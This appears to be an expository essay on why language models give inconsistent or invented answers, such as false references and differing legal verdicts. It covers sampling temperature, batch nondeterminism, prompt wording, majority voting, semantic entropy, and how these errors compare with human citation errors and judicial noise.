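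European data protection law does not require harm to reputation or the existence of the work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, including the statement "Keyes wrote this paper". Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives the person a right to have errors corrected. Both articles apply even if the error is flattering. The LG München I judges did not apply the GDPR because it protects only human beings and the claimants were companies.

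A person who wants money as well must show damage, which can be non-material, such as distress. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the claim depends on fault but that the law presumes it, so the controller has to prove that it was not responsible. The developer would therefore have to show that it had done enough, whereas in an American negligence case like *Walters* the claimant has to show what the developer should have done. This could make a large difference when the evidence is inside the developer's systems, although a researcher might struggle to prove that being credited with an extra publication distressed her.

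EU member states must make exceptions to data protection law for journalism and academic expression, and these may protect a scholarly article that contains a false reference. It is also disputed how the law's duty of accuracy applies to a system that generates a new answer each time. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block the output but not correct it.

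A publisher can easily correct a false reference. The *International Dental Journal* only had to change one entry in a list to credit Cabanac with his preprint. A developer has no such entry to edit, because the model generates the reference anew for each user. The developer can filter replies that mention a particular person, but a broad filter would also remove references to papers that the person really wrote.

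## Different answers to the same question

A language model generates a new reply to each request, so the answer can change even when a user repeats a question word for word. The best-known cause is the random choice of words, but a model can give contradictory answers even with that randomness switched off. The cause matters to legal fault because a user can control some of the variation, while only the developer or deployer can control the rest.

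### Random choice among words

The software works out the probability of each possible next token from a score that the model gives it:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token gets more of the probability.

Suppose a user asks who should win a dispute, and the model gives "buyer" a score of 2.0 and "seller" a score of 1.8, with nothing else in contention. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "buyer" is 7.39/(7.39 + 6.05), or 55 percent. Other temperatures give:

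| Temperature | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. The answer is then "buyer" every time, even though the model gave the two parties almost equal scores. A low temperature makes an answer more repeatable but doesn't add any evidence for it.

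A long reply contains many such choices. If 20 of them were as close as this one, the model would pick the top token at all 20 only about 8 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1. A different token would usually change only the wording, but occasionally one changes the direction of the argument, because the model computes every later score from the text so far.

Users can't always adjust the temperature. OpenAI fixed it at 1 for its model o1, and Claude Opus 5 doesn't accept the setting (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, 2026).

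### Rounding on a shared server

A language model often gives different replies to the same question even with the temperature at 0, a setting that should make the replies identical. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions to score each token, and doing them in a different order can produce slightly different scores.

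A language model can give different answers to the same question because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic split up sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the number of other people sending requests at that moment can affect a user's answer. A common explanation, that the many processors on a graphics chip finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, is largely wrong for language models. When a chip repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same result each time.

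Thinking Machines Lab had the large open model Qwen3-235B write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 had "Queens, New York" and 8 had "New York City".

Both answers are true because Queens is part of New York City, so at that point they differ in wording but are consistent. Rounding can change a choice only when the top scores are almost equal. It would not affect a choice between scores of 2.0 and 1.8, but it could change the choice between "buyer" and "seller" if their scores were much closer.

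*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that Jev, an AI system that marks answers against a list of criteria, changed its verdicts only in close calls. When Jev marked the same set of answers five times, 2.9 percent of its verdicts changed at least once. In each of these cases, the probability Jev gave that the answer met the criterion averaged between 0.4 and 0.6.

Engineers can fix the batch problem by making the programs add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The change also makes the programs slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models on servers, adopted the same approach that month.

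A fixed batch calculation does not guarantee the same answer if the hardware changes. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output. The problem is worse in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

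*Aynaz* (2026) describes a model that graded another program's answers. Its verdicts on 120 cases did not change across three runs on the same set-up. When the researchers moved the software from two graphics chips to one, 24 of 131 verdicts changed, although the answers being graded were identical. Most of the changes were small. Only two concerned whether an answer had explained the right meaning of a term, and both cases were borderline.

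### Changes to the model and to the wording

A provider can also replace or adjust the model behind a service without telling its users. Some services offer a name such as "latest", which may refer to a different version next month. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used such a name in its requests and did not record which version answered in the main runs.

Even a precise model name may not be enough to predict how the model will answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models 30 mechanics problems that had no valid solution, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. They counted how many problems each model rejected instead of reporting as solved. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 in its first three runs. About a day later, with the same prompts and the same reported model name, it rejected only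 12.

Luck on individual problems is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Results for two other Anthropic models barely changed, going from 7 to 9 and from 28 to 27. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether Opus 5 varies more than was apparent from three runs. Someone trying to reproduce an old answer for a court may face the same uncertainty.

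A model may also give different answers when users phrase the same question differently. This matters to anyone who treats a model's answer as evidence, although it is not inconsistency in the strict sense. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* was a dispute over whether an insurance policy for landscaping work covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The American judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Legal scholars call this practice generative interpretation, and *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises it.

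In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much the format of such a question affects the answer. They asked 15 models about each of 138 insurance scenarios in nine ways. One version asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two lettered options.

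Across 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, all nine versions of the question led to the same conclusion in only 9. When the wording changed from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered", the share of scenarios that one model with 70 billion parameters treated as covered shifted by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party keeps rewording the question until the model gives the answer the party wants.

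Unanimity across nine versions is a strict test, though. In one version, the model was asked whether it disagreed that John was not covered, a wording that people also find confusing. GPT-4, the only commercial model in the study, reached the same conclusion in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Several of the other models were base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, and three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

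Newer models may be less sensitive. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, with 30 repetitions and five rewordings, and found that the replies stayed close in meaning. This measure is more forgiving than asking who won, since two long replies can be similar overall and still differ on the point that matters. Consistency under repetition also doesn't guarantee consistency under rewording, and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that a model used as a judge can gain one while losing the other.

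### How often legal answers change

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their 500 legal questions from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names to make the models less likely to recognise the case. They set the temperature to 0 and called a model unstable on a question if its 20 replies did not all favour the same party.

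| Model | Unstable | Replies that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

OpenAI's o1 answered 50 of the questions and was unstable on 14 of them (28 percent). It was probably steadier than GPT-4o, even though its temperature of 1 should have made it the most erratic.

These percentages are higher than the chance that a second answer will contradict the first, because one stray reply in 20 was enough to count a question as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions with only one stray reply. If a model favours one party 95 percent of the time, two of its replies will disagree only about 10 percent of the time.

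A lawyer would also find it hard to guess which questions are risky. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is more than the 12 or so expected if the models' instability were unrelated. Most of the instability was specific to one model or another, and question length made no clear difference except for Gemini.

Another experiment, which repeated each task far more often, found much lower consistency on some tasks and almost perfect consistency on others. Its author summarises it in the National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 each carried out legal tasks 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make their answers as repeatable as possible. The tasks came in a complex version and in a simpler one with fewer and shorter parts. The ranges below cover the four models:

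| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research (finding and citing authorities) | under 26% | 21–75% |

The author suggests splitting a long question into several short ones, and the difference between the two columns supports this. The author also writes that it is virtually impossible to remove inconsistency completely from leading models under current conditions. That is true for a law firm using a commercial service. But the Feynman experiment shows that whoever runs the server can remove the inconsistency caused by batch size, although doing so makes the model somewhat slower.

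### Why the measurements disagree

These two legal studies differ partly in how they define consistency. The National Law Review study required answers to match in both reasoning and outcome, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recorded only which party won. Two replies that favour the buyer for different reasons would therefore be inconsistent in the first study but consistent in the second.

Tasks with several parts also give a model more chances to differ from its previous answer. If each of five parts independently matches 90 percent of the time, all five will match only 59 percent of the time. Research is an extreme case because dozens of authorities may be relevant. Two good lists of cases can have little in common, so a low score does not necessarily mean the model contradicted itself.

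In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from a set of court judgments twice, both times at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed random seed. It found 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other, and a tax-law expert matched 63 between the two. For the matched issues, the lists of legal references overlapped by 73 percent. Anyone relying on a single run would have missed some issues that the other found, though neither run was plainly wrong.

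Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties because each answer is a single letter. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each general-knowledge question ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the same option at least nine times on 53 to 79 percent of the questions. Three medium-sized models did so on 96 to 99 percent. The researchers conclude that limited consistency is mostly a problem of small models.

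That conclusion holds for questions with fixed options and a known answer, and it fits the top row of the legal table. It does not extend to disputed questions, which the leading commercial models at the time often answered inconsistently. A short list of options does not always make answers consistent, either. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* reports a 2025 test in which a program judged scientific statements true or false ten times each. It gave the same answer all ten times for only 73 percent of the statements.

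Small models are not always less consistent than large ones. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models made the same judgments five times at a temperature of 0. Agreement never fell below 95.5 percent, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was more consistent than GPT-4o. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only at temperatures of 0.3 or higher, which probably explains much of the difference. In their test, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was sure of 53 percent of its answers at 0.3 but only 11 percent at 1.

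### Models released in 2026

Newer models differ a good deal in how consistently they answer. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted how particular people would answer two survey questions, with ten runs at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 or higher. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

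*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had models judge three times whether an argument was persuasive. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times in 89.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.5 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 45 programming tasks with identical settings and compared the runs in pairs. The outcome differed in 6 of 135 comparisons, or 4.4 percent.

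Two models with similar scores can differ in reliability. In Yang and Wang's test of solvable engineering problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compared models on long programming tasks, running each model five times on each task. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 9. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can make several attempts and check them, and Astra is better for someone who will use the first answer.

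An overall score can hide this kind of variation. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1's total score was the steadiest, changing by only about 0.4 points between runs, but its results on individual tasks varied the most of any model. The total stayed steady because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. A developer could truthfully advertise a stable benchmark score for a model that gives an individual user very different results from one day to the next.

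None of these tests uses legal questions on which judges disagree. Every model in the two legal studies is out of date, so it is unclear how consistently the leading models of late 2026 would answer the same questions.

### What a majority vote can do

One way to get a steadier answer is to ask several times and take the most common reply. Suppose a model favours the buyer in 70 percent of independent runs. Two runs will then disagree with probability

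2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

or 42 percent of the time. The probability that at least three runs out of five favour the buyer is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Suppose a model is asked several times who should win a dispute, and each run independently has a 70 percent chance of favoring the buyer. A majority vote then favors the buyer 84 percent of the time with five runs and 90 percent with nine. The vote is much more predictable than a single answer, but the calculation doesn't use the law or the facts of the dispute. With five runs, voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 70 to 84 percent if the buyer should win, but lowers it from 30 to 16 percent if the seller should.

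Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. The models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with the courts only about half the time, so there is little reason to think voting would have improved them. Agreement with the court is a rough measure of accuracy, since the judges themselves had split. Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent of the three models but was no more accurate than GPT-4o.

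Agreement between different models can be misleading too. The same three models agreed with each other in 70 to 79 percent of comparisons, far more often than with the courts. This may be because they learned from similar text, or because o1's summaries slanted the questions towards one side. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), human examiners split between two reasonable readings of a marking rule for the Thai bar exam, while 22 of 26 models came close to the same reading. Someone who consulted only the models would probably not have known that the rule was open to dispute.

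In other cases, each model answers consistently but the models disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised on whether to break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. Without any instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. A client who repeatedly put the question to GPT-5 would see no sign that the advice depended on which company's model he had chosen.

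### Detecting inventions by asking again

Repeating a question can help to expose an invented reference, although it can't show that an answer is right. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) took references that a model had produced and asked it several times who had written each one, then used a further question to estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The reference was probably invented if the lists varied, while similar lists meant that the model had probably seen the work in training.

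This works because a model gives most of the probability to the authors' names when it has learned them, but spreads it over many plausible surnames when the title is invented. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai varied for the same reason. Asking who wrote a paper is also less leading than asking whether it exists, since a model can answer yes to the second question without recalling anything about the paper.

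The questions have to be separate requests, because a model is likely to repeat an earlier answer it can see. The temperature also has to be above 0. Lawyers might choose 0 for reliability, but the model may then give the same invented authors every time, which would hide the warning sign of inconsistent answers.

The method can make mistakes in both directions. A model may name different authors each time for a real but obscure paper, making it look invented. It may also attribute an invented paper to the same famous specialist every time, making it look real. Where a good index exists, searching it is more reliable and takes about the same effort.

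Semantic entropy applies the same idea to answers of any kind. The software collects several replies, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the replies are spread among the groups:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of replies in group c. If ten replies all have the same meaning, H is 0. If seven favour the buyer and three the seller, H is 0.61, and if all ten have different meanings, H is 2.30. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording alone from raising H, so "Queens, New York" and "New York City" could fall into one group. A high H can mean the model is guessing.

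A low value is much less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. The researchers took a wrong answer that a model gave when it always chose the most likely token, then drew 15 more answers with random sampling. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy in that study rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 88 percent of the time when errors varied. For self-consistent errors, it did so 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is almost bound to happen, since an error that never varies has an entropy of 0 and no correct answer can score lower. More worryingly, such errors did not become rarer in larger models, and sometimes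 became more common.

Pinhanez and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was consistently wrong on 18 percent of all the general-knowledge questions, and Mixtral 8x7B on 29 percent. The latest models know more but still make such errors. In the contract tests in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 of 30 questions, and four of those answers were wrong.

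A higher temperature can expose some of these errors. The table gives the share of questions on which two of the models in Pinhanez and colleagues' test were sure, followed by how often they were right when sure:

| Temperature | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53%, right 81% | 96%, right 84% |
| 0.7 | 25%, right 93% | 91%, right 87% |
| 1.0 | 11%, right 94% | 87%, right 88% |

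When a model repeats an answer only because it scores slightly higher than the alternatives, raising the temperature makes its answers vary. The answers that stay the same at higher temperatures are therefore more likely to be correct, but there are fewer of them, and the small model has hardly any. Even at the highest temperature, about one in eight of the larger model's consistent answers was wrong.

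On harder questions, agreement is an even poorer guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers to each question. GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the other models', but on a set of difficult science questions it was wrong 48 percent of the time when more than 80 percent of its answers matched. Some of the agreement was on an option's position in the list rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent.

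Changing the order of the options or the wording of the question can catch some errors that repeating the question misses. These checks may matter more for models that reason at length before answering, because *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* finds that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. If an error persists after rewording, the user has to look for evidence outside the model, by searching an index for a reference or reading the authorities on a disputed question of law.

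## How these errors differ from human errors

People have built safeguards around the mistakes they expect from one another. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such safeguards are poorly suited to language models. They say AI mistakes differ most in their "weirdness", not in their number or severity. If so, someone who checks a model's work as they would a colleague's may miss its errors. The essay contains no measurements, so the claim needs testing against other evidence.

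### What people get wrong when they cite

Researchers have been counting human citation errors since the 1980s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 claims in medical publications against the sources cited for them. The citations dated from 1984 to 2022. Overall, 16.9 percent were wrong and 8.0 percent were seriously wrong, and accuracy did not improve over the period.

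These are miscitations. In a serious one, the source does not support the claim at all. For example, a statement that immediate memory stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In one minor miscitation, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The error rate depends partly on how researchers count. In an earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Jergas and Baethge found a rate of 25.4 percent. Some of the 28 studies they reviewed had reported only the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When Jergas and Baethge adjusted for this, the rate fell to 17.0 percent. A separate recalculation, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017), gave 14.5 percent. By these two lower figures, about one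 citation in six or seven was wrong before language models could have been the cause.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) checked 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the official record. The references came from computing education papers published from 2021 to early 2026. In 229 cases, the database was wrong and the printed paper was correct. Another 225 references had real errors in the author list, most often a missing name. One reference to a brain imaging paper left out two of its six authors.

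A wider search then turned up 30 references with details that must have been made up. Thirteen appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 attached false authors to a real title, and one of these credited three prominent scholars with a paper they did not write. All 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026, but the search may have missed earlier cases because Denny and colleagues followed up an unmatched title only if the reference named one of the field's own journals or conferences. Unlike the human slips, which mostly left out true details, the suspected machine errors added false but plausible ones.

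Models also make mistakes that people make, such as citing the wrong law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions, without web access. Only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct. Some of the rest were real but wrong for the question, and others did not exist.

### An article that nobody wrote

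People have also cited a nonexistent paper hundreds of times. The publisher Elsevier made up a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, dated 2000, to show authors how to format their own references. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, tried to look the paper up because it seemed interesting and the first author's surname was one letter away from that of a former colleague, John van de Geer. An Italian journal with almost the same name as the one cited did exist, but it had started only in 2002, and the cited volume number, 163, was implausible in a field where journals normally produce one volume a year.

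In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 publications that cited a nonexistent paper. Nearly 90 percent were conference papers, many of them in an Elsevier series. Harzing traced the citation to a conference's submission template, which ended with it as a sample reference. Some authors had typed their paper into the template and forgotten to delete the sample.

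That doesn't explain everything. In *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), Harzing reported that the total had passed 500. She read 11 of the latest journal articles and found that three listed the reference without using it, while eight cited it in support of a statement that had nothing to do with writing articles. Six of those eight numbered it 1 in their list. She suspects that authors and editors miss such mistakes because the references are numbered, and that a bug in the typesetting software may contribute.

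So a nonexistent work in a reference list does not prove that a machine wrote the list. But the careless authors in this case only copied a single false reference, which Elsevier had composed on purpose and without meaning to deceive. An editor who has heard of it can search for it by name. A language model composes a new reference to suit each request, so editors have no list of known false references to search for.

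### Signs that a source is unreliable

People who don't know a subject usually show it. Schneier and Sanders write that someone who makes calculus mistakes will probably also answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions, while a model is as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. This slightly overstates the contrast, since models sometimes decline to answer.

The phantom reference fits their description of people. Harzing looked at papers from the sort of conference where it was common, and found poor English, incomplete references and a few papers with under three pages of fairly incoherent statements. An attentive editor would have had several reasons to distrust such papers before reaching the reference list. By contrast, most papers with references invented by a language model contain only one or two, among many genuine ones.

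Manrique and colleagues measured something close to this difference in models' written answers. Another language model scored each answer for relevance, meaning how directly it addressed the question, and two models scored its correctness against an expert's answer. Models with higher relevance tended to have lower correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46). Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest relevance, 0.82, and a correctness of 0.34. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 for relevance and 0.45 for correctness. A user who picks the model with the most relevant answers may well pick one of the less accurate models. Because the correlation is across models, it does not show that a given model's wrong answers look better than its right ones.

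There is little experimental evidence on how well readers recognise a false reference. Denny and colleagues, who were looking for false references, report that many of those they suspected were genuine. Some of the invented references contained detectable errors. One had "et al." between an author's first name and surname, which a careful reader could notice. Another gave page numbers at which no paper in the volume began, which a reader could discover only by checking the volume.

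A journal's reputation does not reliably predict how often its papers contain miscitations or invented references. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for more influential journals to have fewer miscitations (a correlation of −0.25). Zhao and colleagues sorted biomedical journals into ten groups by influence. The top group had the lowest rate of invented references and the bottom group the highest, but rates in the groups between them ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no clear trend. Papers by a single author or a small team had higher rates than those by large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the draft.

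### Which questions go wrong

Human mistakes cluster at the edge of what a person knows. Schneier and Sanders's January 2025 description of model errors is wrong about current models. They wrote that a model's errors do not cluster this way, and that it may be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

All 15 models correctly answered 95 of the 305 multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test. If each model's errors had fallen at random across the questions, all 15 would have been right on only about three. Average accuracy was also higher in labour law (81 percent) than in procedural law (71 percent). Invented references also cluster in recent publications and specialised fields.

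But the errors cluster in places a person would not expect. All 15 models missed a question on the composition of Congress, apparently because the right option was "none" and the models tended to choose a concrete answer. On short-answer questions, the models did best at medium difficulty and worse on the simplest and the hardest. The simplest included which judge had decided a case. A lawyer may simply look that up, but a model without search has to recall a fact that may have appeared only once in its training text.

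A weaker version of Schneier and Sanders's claim is still useful. A model's errors follow a pattern, but the pattern depends largely on how often the training text covered something and how the user worded the question. A supervisor can sensibly check only the difficult parts of a junior colleague's memo, but doing the same with a model's memo would leave the case names and dates unchecked.

### One model, many users

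When many people rely on one source, they tend to be wrong together. Suppose 1,000 law firms look up the same filing deadline, and each has a 2 percent chance of getting it wrong. If they work separately, about 20 will be wrong, and nearly always between 10 and 30. If they all ask one model that gives them all the same answer, the average is still 20, but there is a 98 percent chance that no firm is wrong and a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 are.

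A second opinion is less useful when both opinions rely on the same model. If two clerks each err in 2% of cases and work independently, both will be wrong in only one case in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02). If both put the question to the same model, the second check may add nothing, because the model could give them the same wrong answer.

A language model can give different users different answers to the same question. False birthdays and invented authors often change from one request to the next, so these errors are spread across users much as human slips are. The errors that users share are mostly the ones a model repeats every time.

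Different models often make the same mistakes, so switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

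The Colombian results are similar. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote of all 15 models, which was right on 84.3 percent of the questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75 percent, so the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time if their errors had been independent.

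Neither study tested people on the same questions, and people share errors too. A good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer, and many students who don't know the right one choose it. Some of the shared errors may also come from faults in the test, since one of the hardest Colombian questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 already settled events from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

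The size of the correlation determines how much a further opinion is worth. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This gives:

| Forecasters consulted | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

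When models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, consulting three models is only slightly better than consulting one, and consulting a thousand is hardly better than consulting three. But Spiro's figure exaggerates the contrast with people. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this measure, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. The human range comes from other research, so it may not be inflated in the same way.

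Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He tracked the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people who were learning the truth. The test was too small to detect a modest influence, and Metaculus users are better forecasters than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

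Kim and colleagues simulated a case in which people would have less choice. Twenty firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). Human recruiters would presumably also have rejected some of the applicants who got no interview, because they were unsuited to the job. The simulation therefore shows that different models produce similar rankings, but not how many applicants they excluded by making the same mistake.

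The phantom reference was a shared error too, since one template misled hundreds of authors who had never met. Shared errors from a widely used language model can reach further, because they can occur on any subject its users ask about, whereas a faulty template puts the same wrong line in every paper.

### Judges who disagree with each other and with themselves

People also give different answers to the same question, and the law has long tolerated this. The National Law Review article on 1,000 repetitions of legal tasks argues that human and model inconsistency are fundamentally different. It contends that human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns, while a model's is random noise with no discernible trigger.

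American asylum decisions are strong evidence that human judgments follow patterns. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that an applicant's chances depended heavily on the judge's gender and earlier career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. Pickens (2019) charts the book's figures in *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*. Female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of cases and male judges in 37 percent. Among judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation, the rates were higher, at 64 percent for women and 43 percent for men.

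Such gaps could arise if some judges heard stronger cases. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* addresses this by comparing judges within the same court. If the court assigns cases at random, each judge who hears enough of them gets an equivalent mix, so the merits of the cases cannot explain the gap. This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between courts. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* points out that the mix of cases and access to lawyers both vary from court to court, and that 91 percent of applicants without a lawyer lose.

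Criminal sentences also vary from judge to judge. The National Law Review article cites a study of US federal courts by Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), which found that the average sentences of two typical judges in 1986–87 differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months.

But these figures all describe differences between judges, while the model experiments repeated a question to the same model. Two asylum judges are more like two different models, which can also differ consistently, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did over breaking a contract. Repeating a question to one model is like giving one judge the same case twice without her noticing, which courts do not do.

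Researchers have also asked professionals to make the same judgment twice. *Noise* (2016), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors, describes software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71 percent on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61. Kahneman later called this variation in one person's judgment from one occasion to another "occasion noise". Fatigue or mood may cause some of it, but usually nobody can tell which cause changed a particular decision.

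Human and machine variation both contain patterns as well as noise. A model's variation also has causes, and an engineer who controls the server can remove much of it, which no one can do with a judge. A user can repeat a question twenty times to see how stable the answer is, whereas an asylum seeker gets one hearing. But the asylum seeker's lawyer can look up the judge's record, while a user who asks once has no warning that the next answer would have been different.

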